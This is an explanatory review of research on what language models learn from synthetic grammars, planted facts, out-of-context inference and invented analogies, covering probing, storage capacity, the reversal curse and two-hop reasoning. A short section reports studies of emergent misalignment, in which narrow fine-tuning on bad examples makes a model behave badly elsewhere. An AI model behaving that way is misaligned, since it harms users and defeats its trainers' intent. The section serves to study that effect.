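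A grammar can have compact rules and still be hard for networks to learn. In the 2023 experiments, networks had to name a string's top symbol. The researchers tuned some grammars so that no single pair of tokens helped predict the answer. These grammars were as compact as the others, but deep networks did little better than chance on them, even after training on more than 90% of the possible strings. Prediction can uncover deep rules that produce simple statistical patterns, but it may miss equally simple rules that don't produce them.

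### What the later experiments add

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) changed the input in two ways to test whether transformers represent the hidden symbols. In the small grammar above, replacing "ca" with "bd" keeps the hidden symbol I, while replacing it with "ab" changes the symbol to K. Once a transformer had learned a level, its final activations changed when the hidden symbol did, but hardly at all when only the expansion changed. The transformers also learned the levels in order of depth. The results are a small but clear case of learning a pattern built on other patterns, because the transformers treated different strings as the same when they played the same role.

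For each extra level, the transformers needed $m^2$ times as much data, while convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, needed only $m$ times as much. With six expansions per symbol ($m = 6$), that is 36 times as much data for the transformers and 6 times for the convolutional networks. A shared filter lets a network use a rule everywhere as soon as it has learned the rule in one place. When the researchers removed this sharing, the convolutional networks learned the later levels about as slowly as the transformers did. The transformers needed as much data as if they had to discover the same rule separately at different distances, whereas Hinton expects models to store common structure only once. However, these transformers were simplified and had only attention layers.

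In all of these grammars, the shape of the tree is fixed. A reader of English also has to work out where phrases begin and end. In a sentence that starts "The complex houses", "houses" could be a noun or the main verb. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) added this problem by letting symbols expand into either pairs or triples. They proved that an algorithm could recover the rules from correlations between the top symbol and short runs of tokens, and calculated how the amount of data it needs grows with the grammar. The amount of data transformers needed grew as predicted. The training data gave the top symbol of each string, though, so this is weaker evidence about next-token prediction.

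The order of learning depends on the grammar. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, trained two-layer transformers on four-token strings and varied how many expansions each symbol regularly used. When each symbol had many, the transformers learned one level at a time. The training time grew in proportion to the vocabulary size $V$ for the first level and to about $V^3$ for the second. With a vocabulary of 48, training had to run about a thousand times longer before the transformer used the first two tokens. When each symbol had only a few expansions, the transformer learned both levels together, in a time that grew roughly as $\sqrt V$.

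Real languages also use some constructions far more often than others. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) found that unequal rule frequencies change the details of the learning curve for next-token prediction but not its overall rate.

Cagnetta and Wyart tested one part of their theory on real text, using lines from Shakespeare and Wikipedia articles, both split into single characters. In the Shakespeare text, correlations between characters weakened with distance at a rate that implies a model needs about seven times as much text to double the context it can use. The losses of transformers trained on this text fitted the prediction, and the Wikipedia results were similar. The test supports the link between the amount of training data and usable context, but it doesn't show that the transformers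 had identified phrases or clauses.

### Reading the tree inside a trained model

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) used much longer strings and ordinary next-token training. Its main grammars have seven levels, and each symbol expands into two or three others, giving strings of up to 729 tokens. The hardest grammars have only three symbols on each level, so the text consists entirely of 1s, 2s and 3s. A short run such as "3 3 1" could come from several symbols, and a reader often can't tell which without looking at the rest of the string. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that checking a string by hand, with all the rules available, might take half an hour and some scratch paper.

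The networks, which were the same size as the smallest GPT-2, had to complete new strings from the first 50 tokens. The hardest grammar can produce over $10^{80}$ strings, so there was almost no chance that a network had seen the same opening in training. Most completions were correct, meaning that the entire string obeyed the grammar. The networks' probabilities were also nearly right. On the hardest grammar, the original GPT-2 design's average penalty per token was only about 0.005 higher than a perfect predictor's. For a version that represents how far apart tokens are, it was about 0.0004 higher.

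Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes to read the tree from the last layer's activations. For every token, the probe had to name the hidden symbol above it on each level. These were the accuracies on the hardest grammar:

| Level of the tree | GPT-2 design | With relative distances | DeBERTa | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Second | 98% | 98% | 99.6% | 50% |
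| Third | 94% | 95% | 96% | 45% |
| Fourth | 88% | 93% | 84% | 59% |
| Just below the top | 86% | 94% | 78% | 69% |

The untrained network is an important control because a probe can do quite well by learning from the tokens themselves. DeBERTa learns to fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that DeBERTa represents the top of the tree less well because nearby tokens are usually enough to fill a gap.

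The probes in the table read the whole string at once. A second set could also identify a phrase's symbol from only the activations at the phrase's last token. That token is the earliest point at which a left-to-right reader has seen the whole phrase. Attention heads tended to connect the ends of neighbouring phrases.

Both findings fit a standard method of parsing called dynamic programming. To find out whether tokens 1 to 9 form a phrase, you first work out which shorter stretches form phrases and save the answers. If tokens 1 to 4 form a B, tokens 5 to 9 form a C, and a rule turns A into B followed by C, then the whole stretch can be an A. The networks held the saved answers in roughly the right places, and their attention connected those places. But probes and attention patterns are correlational evidence, and dynamic programming can be carried out in exponentially many ways. Allen-Zhu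 and Li don't claim to have identified which one the networks used.

Networks trained only on error-free strings also performed poorly when the opening contained errors. Adding errors to 10% of the training data helped a lot, but the networks then learned to switch between correct and incorrect modes of writing. A model can represent a grammar very accurately and still produce ungrammatical text because its training text contained errors.

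Allen-Zhu and Li also used a grammar based on English, derived from the hand-parsed sentences of the Penn Treebank, which produces strings averaging 28 tokens. GPT-2-style networks with only about 100,000 parameters learned it well. The nesting in ordinary English therefore seems easy enough for large models to learn. But a model trained on real text has to infer the grammar from sentences that also carry meaning, and a simpler rule may fit most of them equally well. Cagnetta and Wyart cite studies in which transformers trained on data that fitted both a nested and a non-nested rule didn't consistently prefer the nested one.

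### Unlimited nesting and written-out steps

The main grammars in these experiments are nested but not fully recursive. Each level has its own symbols, so a phrase can't contain another of the same kind, and the tree always stops at a fixed depth. In English, by contrast, clauses can nest inside clauses with no limit in principle.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before it outputs a token. That is enough for some nested problems, such as checking whether brackets of one type match, which can be done by counting how many are open. Evaluating a nested logical formula is harder, because the value of the outer part depends on the values of the inner parts. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with realistic numerical precision can compute no more in one pass than a certain class of fixed-depth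 circuits. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, such circuits can't evaluate formulas of unlimited depth.

This limit applies to a single pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps can read them back as input and continue from there. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs by several groups that transformers can in principle carry out any computation if they can write enough intermediate steps. These proofs show that suitable parameters exist but don't establish that training will find them.

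Gaitonde and colleagues studied a related limit, on how much earlier text a model can see. They started with a tree in which every node has a different colour from its parent, and used only the bottom row of colours as text. One experiment used three colours, four children per node and six levels, which gives strings of 4,096 tokens. If a node's four children include all three colours, no colour is left for the node, and the string is invalid. Models that could see only a short stretch of preceding text tended to produce strings that were valid locally but didn't fit any tree. To avoid this without notes, a model needs a context that grows in proportion to the length of the string.

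With notes, a model needs only enough working memory to track its place in the tree and the colours above it. The memory needed grows with the number of levels, and so only with the logarithm of the string's length. Gaitonde and colleagues proved that such a model can reproduce the language exactly, and transformers trained with notes did so in practice with far shorter contexts. But the researchers designed the notes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would invent them.

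### Nested sentences in English

One test of nesting in natural language uses sentences such as "The keys that the man beside the doors carries are heavy". A model that follows the nesting should predict "carries" and "are", even though the nearest noun to "carries" is the plural "doors". Early studies found that models were less reliable than people on the hardest sentences of this type. Andrew Lampinen, then at DeepMind, argued in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022) that the comparison was unfair, because the people had received instructions and practice and the models had not. Given a short prompt with examples, DeepMind's Chinchilla model did better than the people had, and handled deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

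Completing a nested sentence is different from explaining its structure. *Large language models and (non-)linguistic recursion* (Dąbkowski and Beguš, June 2023) proposed prompts for testing whether GPT-4 could analyse recursion explicitly, both in language and outside it. A broader study, *Large Linguistic Models* (Beguš and colleagues, 2023, later revised to cover newer systems), compared GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and o1 on tasks that included identifying types of recursion, separating the readings of ambiguous sentences and drawing tree diagrams. o1 did far better than the other three. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results give at most a rough lower bound for current systems.

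Beguš and colleagues suspect that o1 did better because it writes out a chain of reasoning before answering. That would fit the theory about intermediate steps, but o1 also differed from the other models in its training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Textbooks also explain recursion and tree diagrams at length, so o1 could have learned how to analyse a sentence from linguists' descriptions as well as from the structure of ordinary text.

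## Models trained on planted facts

A model trained on an artificial grammar can learn structure but no facts, because a string such as "3 3 1" isn't about anything. To study how models learn facts, researchers make up people, songs or cities, describe them in ordinary English and train a model on the descriptions. The researchers then know every sentence from which the model could have learned an answer.

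In these experiments, "knowing" a fact involves three separate abilities. A model has stored a fact if it can complete the sentence that stated it. It can retrieve the fact if it can also answer a differently worded question about it. It can combine the fact with another if it can use the two to reach a conclusion that neither contains. Models often have one of these abilities without the next.

### Stored but out of reach

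Allen-Zhu and Li, who also ran the experiments on grammars of 1s, 2s and 3s, made up 100,000 people for a 2023 study. Each person has a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. The employer determines the city of work, but a program picked everything else at random, so knowing a person's university doesn't help predict their employer. Each person's facts are stated in a six-sentence biography.

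Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. The model can learn the question format from fine-tuning, but it has to get the test answers from the biographies.

When each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model learned the text almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time, yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions. A model five times larger still failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Rewording and shuffling the text helped far more:

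| Biographies for each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Probes traced the failure to the fixed order of the facts. In the single biographies, a person's employer always came after their birth date, birth city, university and major, so the model could predict the employer from all those facts together without linking it to the name. A probe for the employer was right only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. A question gives the name without the other facts, so the model had no way to retrieve the employer. Accuracy was higher, at 33%, for birth dates, which came right after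 the name.

Shuffling breaks up the sequence of facts, so the name is the only reliable cue. After training on five shuffled wordings, the model represented all six facts as soon as it had read the name.

The model answered many more questions about people with only one biography when its training text also included some "celebrities" with several biographies each. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions and answers for half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for later, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%. So a model's ability to retrieve a fact about one person depends partly on text about other people.

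The results probably carry over to large models, at least roughly. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses the biographies and cites earlier evidence that small models trained on them store and use facts much as large ones do. The training that worked described each person in many different ways, as the web does for famous people. A fact that appears in one wording on one page is much more likely to be stored but never retrieved.

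### How much a parameter can hold

A program chose the facts at random, so the amount of information they contain can be calculated exactly. A birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes 16 bits. The university takes another 8.2 bits, the employer 8.0, the birth city 7.6, the major 6.6, and the choice of pronoun 1. The total is about 47.6 bits per person. The city of work adds nothing because the employer determines it.

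In a 2024 study, Allen-Zhu and Li used this to measure how many bits of fact a model stores per parameter:

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left[\left(\log_2 N_0 - \frac{p_1}{\ln 2}\right) + \left(\log_2 S_0 - \frac{p_2}{\ln 2}\right)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million), and $S_0$ is the number of possible sets of facts about one person. Dividing the average penalties $p_1$ and $p_2$ by $\ln 2$ converts them to bits. The penalties cover only the tokens that state names and facts, so correctly predicting "was born on" does not count. If the model always gives the correct facts a probability of 1, $p_2$ is 0 and each person contributes the full 47.6 bits. If the model guesses at random, the penalty equals the full 47.6 bits and the contribution is 0.

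The names take up space too. A model does best by giving each of the 100,000 real names an equal chance, which takes about 10.6 bits per name. This brings the total for all 100,000 people to about 5.8 million bits.

Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters all stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. At that rate, a model with 3 million parameters could store all the facts about the invented population. The models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, and stored only about 1 bit after 100 exposures. Compressing a trained model's parameters to 8 bits each barely reduced its capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

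Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more facts than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. This comparison is less certain than their measurement of how much models can store, because it depends on their belief that the 20.5 billion words in those sources hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

Uninformative text also reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk, even with 100 exposures to each fact. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text raised this to half as much.

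Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small GPT-2-style models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and they measured how much of it a model had memorised by how many bits shorter the model could make it through compression. By this measure, a model with 1 million parameters can hold about 5,000 such strings.

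The two estimates are compatible because they measure different things. In a random string every token is new information, so the higher figure describes raw storage. A model trained on the biographies also has to learn English phrasing, but the researchers counted only the facts. (The 2-bit estimate came from the penalty on the fact tokens. Morris and colleagues mistakenly attribute it to compressing the parameters, which was a later check.) *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two estimates as a range for factual storage, which is convenient but obscures the difference between them.

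Neither figure measures how much a model can retrieve. Models trained on one fixed biography per person also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, although models trained on such text can answer almost no questions about it.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text, and the results give Hinton's compression argument some support. While the text fitted within a model's capacity, the model memorised individual passages. Once the text exceeded that capacity, the model memorised less of each passage and began to predict unseen text better. One theory they offer is that a model with no room left for individual passages has to share information between them. Large models are trained on far more text than they can memorise. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, and they mention one of that size trained on about 7 terabytes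 of text.

### Learning a fact in one direction

Varied wording doesn't fix every failure of retrieval. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. Other facts appeared in both orders, so that the model had a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed.

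The model answered new questions only when they followed the order of the training text:

| Order in training | Same order in the question | Reverse order in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so its scores of zero did not leave out any partial knowledge. The pattern was the same with larger datasets and other models.

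The training penalty explains why this can happen. Training on the sentence about Barrington makes the film's title more probable after her name, but the penalty has no term for predicting her name from the title. A person who learns the fact can use it in both directions. GPT-4 can too if the sentence is in its prompt, so it can reverse the relation but doesn't do so when it stores the fact during training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this diagnosis with controlled experiments, in which models trained on facts in both orders were almost equally accurate in the two directions.

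Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in the training text. GPT-4 may also have been trained to avoid giving out information about private individuals, although Llama models without such training showed the same gap.

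Researchers have found several remedies for the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised the score of a model with 1 billion parameters from near zero to 50% by changing only the training data. So the curse isn't the fixed limit of left-to-right models that many researchers had thought it was.

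But a model that answers in both directions may have learned each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined the activations of models trained with objectives that improve reversal. The models succeeded only if training had made them predict the name as well as the description, and their activations suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries. That counts against the strongest version of the compression argument, because one entry for "Barrington directed the film" would take less space than two, yet training apparently didn't produce a single entry.

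### Two facts, one answer

A model that can recall a fact may still be unable to use it. In a companion study, Allen-Zhu and Li took models that could give every invented person's birth month and trained them to say whether the month was even-numbered. Even after 25,000 examples, the models couldn't classify new people unless they first wrote out the month, which made the task easy. When comparing two people on an attribute with 100 possible values, the models did barely better than chance, even after 2.5 million examples.

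GPT-4 could do some reasoning silently. For example, it could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in its prompt was even without writing down the sum. But it struggled when it had to recall one of the facts from its parameters.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested models on questions that require combining two stored facts. They invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the pairs, the fine-tuning data included the combined question and its answer, so that a model could learn to combine two facts. For the other 243, the data contained only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings.

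Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they were asked to answer immediately, all four performed at chance level. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the correct city was about as likely as a random one.

The order in which the models store facts doesn't seem to explain the failures. A model processes text one layer at a time, so if it looks up Hay's birthplace in layer 10 and Russ's spouse in layer 20, it identifies Hay too late to use the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half the chains would be in the right order by chance, and the models should have scored around 50%. Forcing Llama to store the marriages in its early layers and the birthplaces in later ones didn't help, and neither did extra training that pushed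 it to represent "Hay" partway through the question.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents Hay differently as an output than as an input. It learns to produce "Hay" when trained on the marriage and to respond to "Hay" when trained on the birthplace, and the two representations may differ too much for one to trigger the other. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then reads it as input. This is a guess, though it fits the earlier evidence summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) that models often retrieve the linking name but fail to use it in later layers.

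Models did combine facts in easier conditions. Llama scored above zero when the two facts shared a training document or appeared together in the prompt. Another experiment joined an invented fact to a real one. The researchers taught Llama that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts like these, Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. No document had connected Nadia with Scala's creator, so Llama must have made the connection itself.

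GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and as models grow, the gap between answering immediately and writing out the steps first may be narrowing for questions about real facts. Scores on these questions are hard to interpret because a training document may already state the answer that the model is supposed to reach by combining two facts. Still, researchers have traced two-step reasoning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, alongside shortcuts.

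*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that the failure begins in pretraining. The researchers trained models on invented people, some of whom appeared in texts that combined facts about several people. The models recalled 97% of the single facts but still failed on questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. Adding more text that combined facts helped the models answer new questions about the people in it, but it didn't help with questions about anyone else, whichever of nine formats was used.

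Karmim and colleagues conclude that such exposure is necessary for silent two-step recall. That seems too strong if it means that everyone in the question needs that exposure, because Nadia had none and Llama still answered some questions correctly. The two studies would agree if only the linking item needs it, though nobody has tested this directly. Scala appears in many documents that connect it with other things, whereas Hay appears only in a few planted sentences.

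These results are less discouraging for the comparison between the compost heap and the bomb than they look. The prompt names both subjects, and GPT-4 wrote several sentences, so it could build on the earlier ones instead of having to find the shared mechanism in a single pass.

### Inferring what no document states

In all the experiments so far, each fact appeared somewhere in the training text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) planted evidence for a fact but left out the fact itself. When a model draws a conclusion from training examples that are absent from the prompt, this is called out-of-context inference.

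Researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless labels such as "City 50337". The training text gave distances and compass directions between these places and known cities, with some error added so that the figures wouldn't match any the model had memorised. For example, it gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, because a few very short distances would have revealed which city was meant.

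The distance from Sydney to the unknown city places that city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city narrows the location to two points, and a third distance shows which is right. To use these distances, a model needs to know roughly where the known cities are, which it can learn from pretraining. Inferring the location then helps the model because treating City 50337 as Paris lets it predict thousands of distances from one piece of information.

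The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each on 25,225 examples, or 5,045 per place. For known cities left out of training, the models' distance estimates were off by 283 km on average. The researchers then asked the models which city City 50337 was, what country it was in, and what people commonly eat there, without including any distances in the prompt. The models consistently beat the baseline on multiple-choice and open questions.

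The baseline in most tests was how often a model gave the same answer when asked about a different label. Comparing results with this baseline helps rule out the possibility that the model has merely learned to say "Paris" often. In another task, with 19 unnamed mathematical functions, a model guessing among the 19 would score 1 in 19.

In that task, GPT-3.5 was trained only on inputs and outputs, such as 19 giving 6. It could then often write the rule as code (divide by 3 and round down), combine it with other operations, and work backwards from an output to an input. In other tasks, models inferred a coin's bias from individual flips, and the values of hidden variables from sums involving several of them. They also beat the baseline when the training text switched at random between two functions that it never named.

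Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the models worked out the answer during training or recalled the examples when asked. They put up to 200 of the examples into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that hadn't been fine-tuned on them. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed with the cities, coins and hidden variables. A model that can't infer the city from 200 distances in its prompt is unlikely to do so by recalling them without writing them out, so the inference probably happened during fine-tuning. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since fine-tuning used many more examples and the prompted model couldn't write out its reasoning, but going from 10 examples to 200 hardly helped.

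The ability was also inconsistent. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, and its distance estimates were less accurate for cities within 2,000 km of the hidden place, probably because it had never seen such short distances in training. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks it was given, which suggests that the ability improves as models grow. But the researchers describe it as unreliable and leave open whether it extends to more complicated structures.

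In the city task, the models learned to link a new label to a place whose geography and food they already knew well from pretraining. The question about food therefore resembles the one about Nadia's programming language, since both combine a newly learned connection with an old fact. To find a self-feeding process in two subjects that no document compares, a model would have to discover a structure they share, not just identify a familiar place.

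### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also teach a model things its trainers never intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on archaic names for birds, and it began to answer as if it were in the nineteenth century, even on topics unrelated to birds.

The model may have inferred a common cause. Text written in the nineteenth century is likely to use old bird names, just as an article set in winter is likely to mention snow. If the date is a latent variable, shifting it once accounts for every training example and also changes the answers to many other questions. Yanghao Su and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's personality in *Character as a latent variable in large language models* (2026).

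Researchers have studied the effect most closely in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in other contexts too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after such training, and found that the shift on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the shift on unrelated test prompts. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that had learned the narrow examples equally well without the wider change, but didn't find a convincing one. Both results are consistent with the narrow and wider changes having a common cause.

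These results also fit a less interesting explanation, which is that fine-tuning may push the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt, and change the behaviour wherever that push matters. The damage was uneven across questions, and Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which answers would get worse by looking at the model's activations before the narrow training. If the model had simply adopted a new character, we might expect it to show more evenly, though people's characters don't show equally in everything they say either.

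The bird-name result is ambiguous for a similar reason. The names already appear alongside other nineteenth-century words in old books, so training that makes them more probable could also make the rest of the period's language more probable. Word associations like those that arrange the months in a circle would be enough to produce this effect. "City 50337" had no such associations, and a model can't identify Paris from its distance of 16,900 km from Sydney without combining that with other distances. The city experiment is therefore much better evidence that training can lead a model to infer an unstated cause.

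## Models trained on invented analogies

Identifying City 50337 as Paris takes inference, but unlike the compost question, it doesn't require matching the parts of one system with those of another. Hinton himself ran an early experiment on such matching. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), he trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same shape. According to *Learning to See Analogies* (2020), the trees contained 24 people and 104 facts, such as "Sophia's father is Marco". When tested on four facts left out of its training, the network got three right in one run and all four in another.

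The network may have inferred missing facts about one family from the other. But it could also have used facts about the same family, since a brother and sister have the same father. A cleaner test would have the network identify the correspondence between the families directly.

### Two sets with the same relations

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, built such a test from meaningless tokens. They take a set of entities, link every entity to every other in both directions, and give each link a random relation label. Then they copy the whole web of labels onto a second set of entities. With three entities per set, the links could look like this:

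| Link in the first set | Label | Matching link in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| P to Q | r1 | X to Y |
| P to R | r2 | X to Z |
| Q to P | r3 | Y to X |
| Q to R | r4 | Y to Z |
| R to P | r5 | Z to X |
| R to Q | r6 | Z to Y |

The training data contains three types of statement. A simple fact, "P r1 Q", links P to Q by the relation r1. A chain, "P r1 r4 R", follows r1 from P to Q and then r4 from Q to R. An analogy, "P f X", uses the token f to mean "corresponds to". The model learns to predict the last token of each statement.

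Suppose the training data includes "P f X" and "Q f Y" but leaves out "R f Z". The model can use r2, which leads from P to R and from P's counterpart, X, to Z. Likewise, r4 leads from Q to R and from Q's counterpart, Y, to Z. R and Z therefore have the same role, so Z completes "R f".

The model could also reach Z by elimination, because X and Y already have partners. The default experiment has the same weakness, because it splits 20 entities into two sets of ten and holds out a tenth of the analogies, which leaves one test question per run. But training works against elimination, because every example such as "P f X" makes all the other answers after f, including Z, less likely. Elimination would also work with any number of relation labels, whereas the model's success depended on that number.

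The default model is tiny, with one layer, one attention head and 128 numbers to represent each token. Its vocabulary includes 10,000 relation labels, although a set of ten entities has only 90 links to label.

### Analogy comes last

The model first memorised the training statements, then learned to complete new chains, and only later completed the missing analogies. Chaining was easier here than in the experiments where models couldn't combine Russ's marriage with Hay's birthplace, probably because the training data included nine-tenths of the chains, which covered almost every entity and label.

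Analogy was also much easier to disrupt than chaining. With 100 relation labels, the model never learned analogy, probably because more than half of the links in a set share their label with another link, whereas with 10,000 labels hardly any do, so a label almost identifies a role by itself. In some runs with 1,000 labels, the model learned the analogies and then lost them as training continued.

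Minegishi and colleagues also varied weight decay, a constant pull on the parameters towards zero that discourages memorising. Mild weight decay (0.01 or 0.1) made analogy appear sooner. Strong weight decay (1.0) stopped analogy from appearing, though the model still learned to chain facts.

The results for model size were less orderly. Models with a width of 64, meaning 64 numbers per token, almost never learned the analogies. Widths of 128 or 256 made learning more likely, but at 512 it became harder again. Deeper models did worse than the one-layer model at first, but they did well once the researchers adjusted the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Minegishi and colleagues therefore caution that the depth result may come from the training settings rather than the architecture. The width result could have a similar cause.

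If the width result is real, it complicates Hinton's argument that compression leads to analogy. The widest models had the most room to memorise everything separately, so their difficulty fits the argument. But the narrowest models did worst, even though their limited capacity should have pushed them most strongly to store common structure once.

The data mattered in other ways too. When the researchers removed many of the simple facts, chaining still worked but analogy disappeared. Randomly changing some labels in the second set, so that the two webs no longer matched exactly, steadily reduced accuracy. Analogy also failed when they held out 90% of the correspondences. Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*, had reached a similar conclusion with networks that learned from images, finding that the choice and presentation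 of the training data mattered more than an elaborate architecture.

### Aligning the sets, then shifting

To see how the model solves the task, imagine that each entity has a vector with only two numbers:

| First set | Vector | Second set | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | X | (1, 1) |
| Q | (4, 0) | Y | (5, 1) |
| R | (1, 3) | Z | (2, 4) |

The two triangles have the same shape, and adding (1, 1) to any member of the first set gives its counterpart. A model can learn this shift from P and Q, then apply it to R to get (2, 4), which is Z. It can do this without being told that R and Z correspond, provided that training on the simple facts has already placed Z there. The arithmetic is the same as in the parallelogram of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman".

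In the trained model, the token f supplies the shift. The attention head copies information about R into f's position, where the network adds it to f's own vector, so that

$$e_{\text{target}} \approx e_{\text{source}} + f$$

Minegishi and colleagues tracked three quantities during training. The first is the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between counterparts:

$$E = \sum_{\text{matched pairs}} \lVert h_s - h_t\rVert^2$$

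In the example, each pair contributes 1² + 1² = 2, for a total of 6. The energy fell substantially before the model began to get the analogies right. Attention from f to the source entity also tended to increase before then. The match between f's vector and the actual step from source to target improved along with the model's accuracy.

The energy is an imperfect measure of alignment, because moving the whole second triangle ten times as far away would make the energy 100 times larger without making the analogy harder to compute. Comparing f directly with the step from source to target gives better evidence for the shift. All three measures are correlational, and Minegishi and colleagues say that stronger tests would require changing the activations and observing the effect.

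The alignment may arise simply because P and X appear with the same relation labels in the same positions, so training pushes their vectors in similar directions, much as it does with the word vectors for "December" and "January". The model has learned a correspondence that no training statement gives, but it may have done so by finding entities that appear in similar contexts.

### The same pattern in pretrained models

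Minegishi and colleagues then gave a similar puzzle to two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The prompt contained all the facts. Item 1 had relation a to item 2 and relation b to item 3, while item 6 had relation a to item 4 and relation b to item 7. Item 1 corresponded to item 6, and the model had to output the item that corresponded to item 3. The researchers scrambled the numbers because a model could solve an orderly version, with items 1 to 3 matching items 4 to 6, by adding 3.

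The smaller Gemma assigned a probability of 0.74 to the correct answer, 7. In both versions, the activations of corresponding items moved closer together in the later layers as the probability of the right answer rose. Llama models showed the same pattern. The larger Gemma also showed it on E-KAR, a set of 868 multiple-choice questions about which pair of terms has the same relation as a given pair.

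The smaller Gemma could fail when the puzzle's notation changed slightly. When the researchers removed the angle brackets and the letter "e" that marked each item, the probability of 7 fell to 0.09 and 6 became the more likely answer. The model's success therefore depended partly on how easily it could recognise the items, though results from a 2024 model of this size are weak evidence of how fragile current models are.

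*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support. When language models solved an analogy, their activations strongly aligned the two situations, but when they failed, the alignment was often weak or in the wrong place. Replacing activations at important tokens corrected some of the failures, which suggests that these activations help produce the answer.

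### When a new fact carries over

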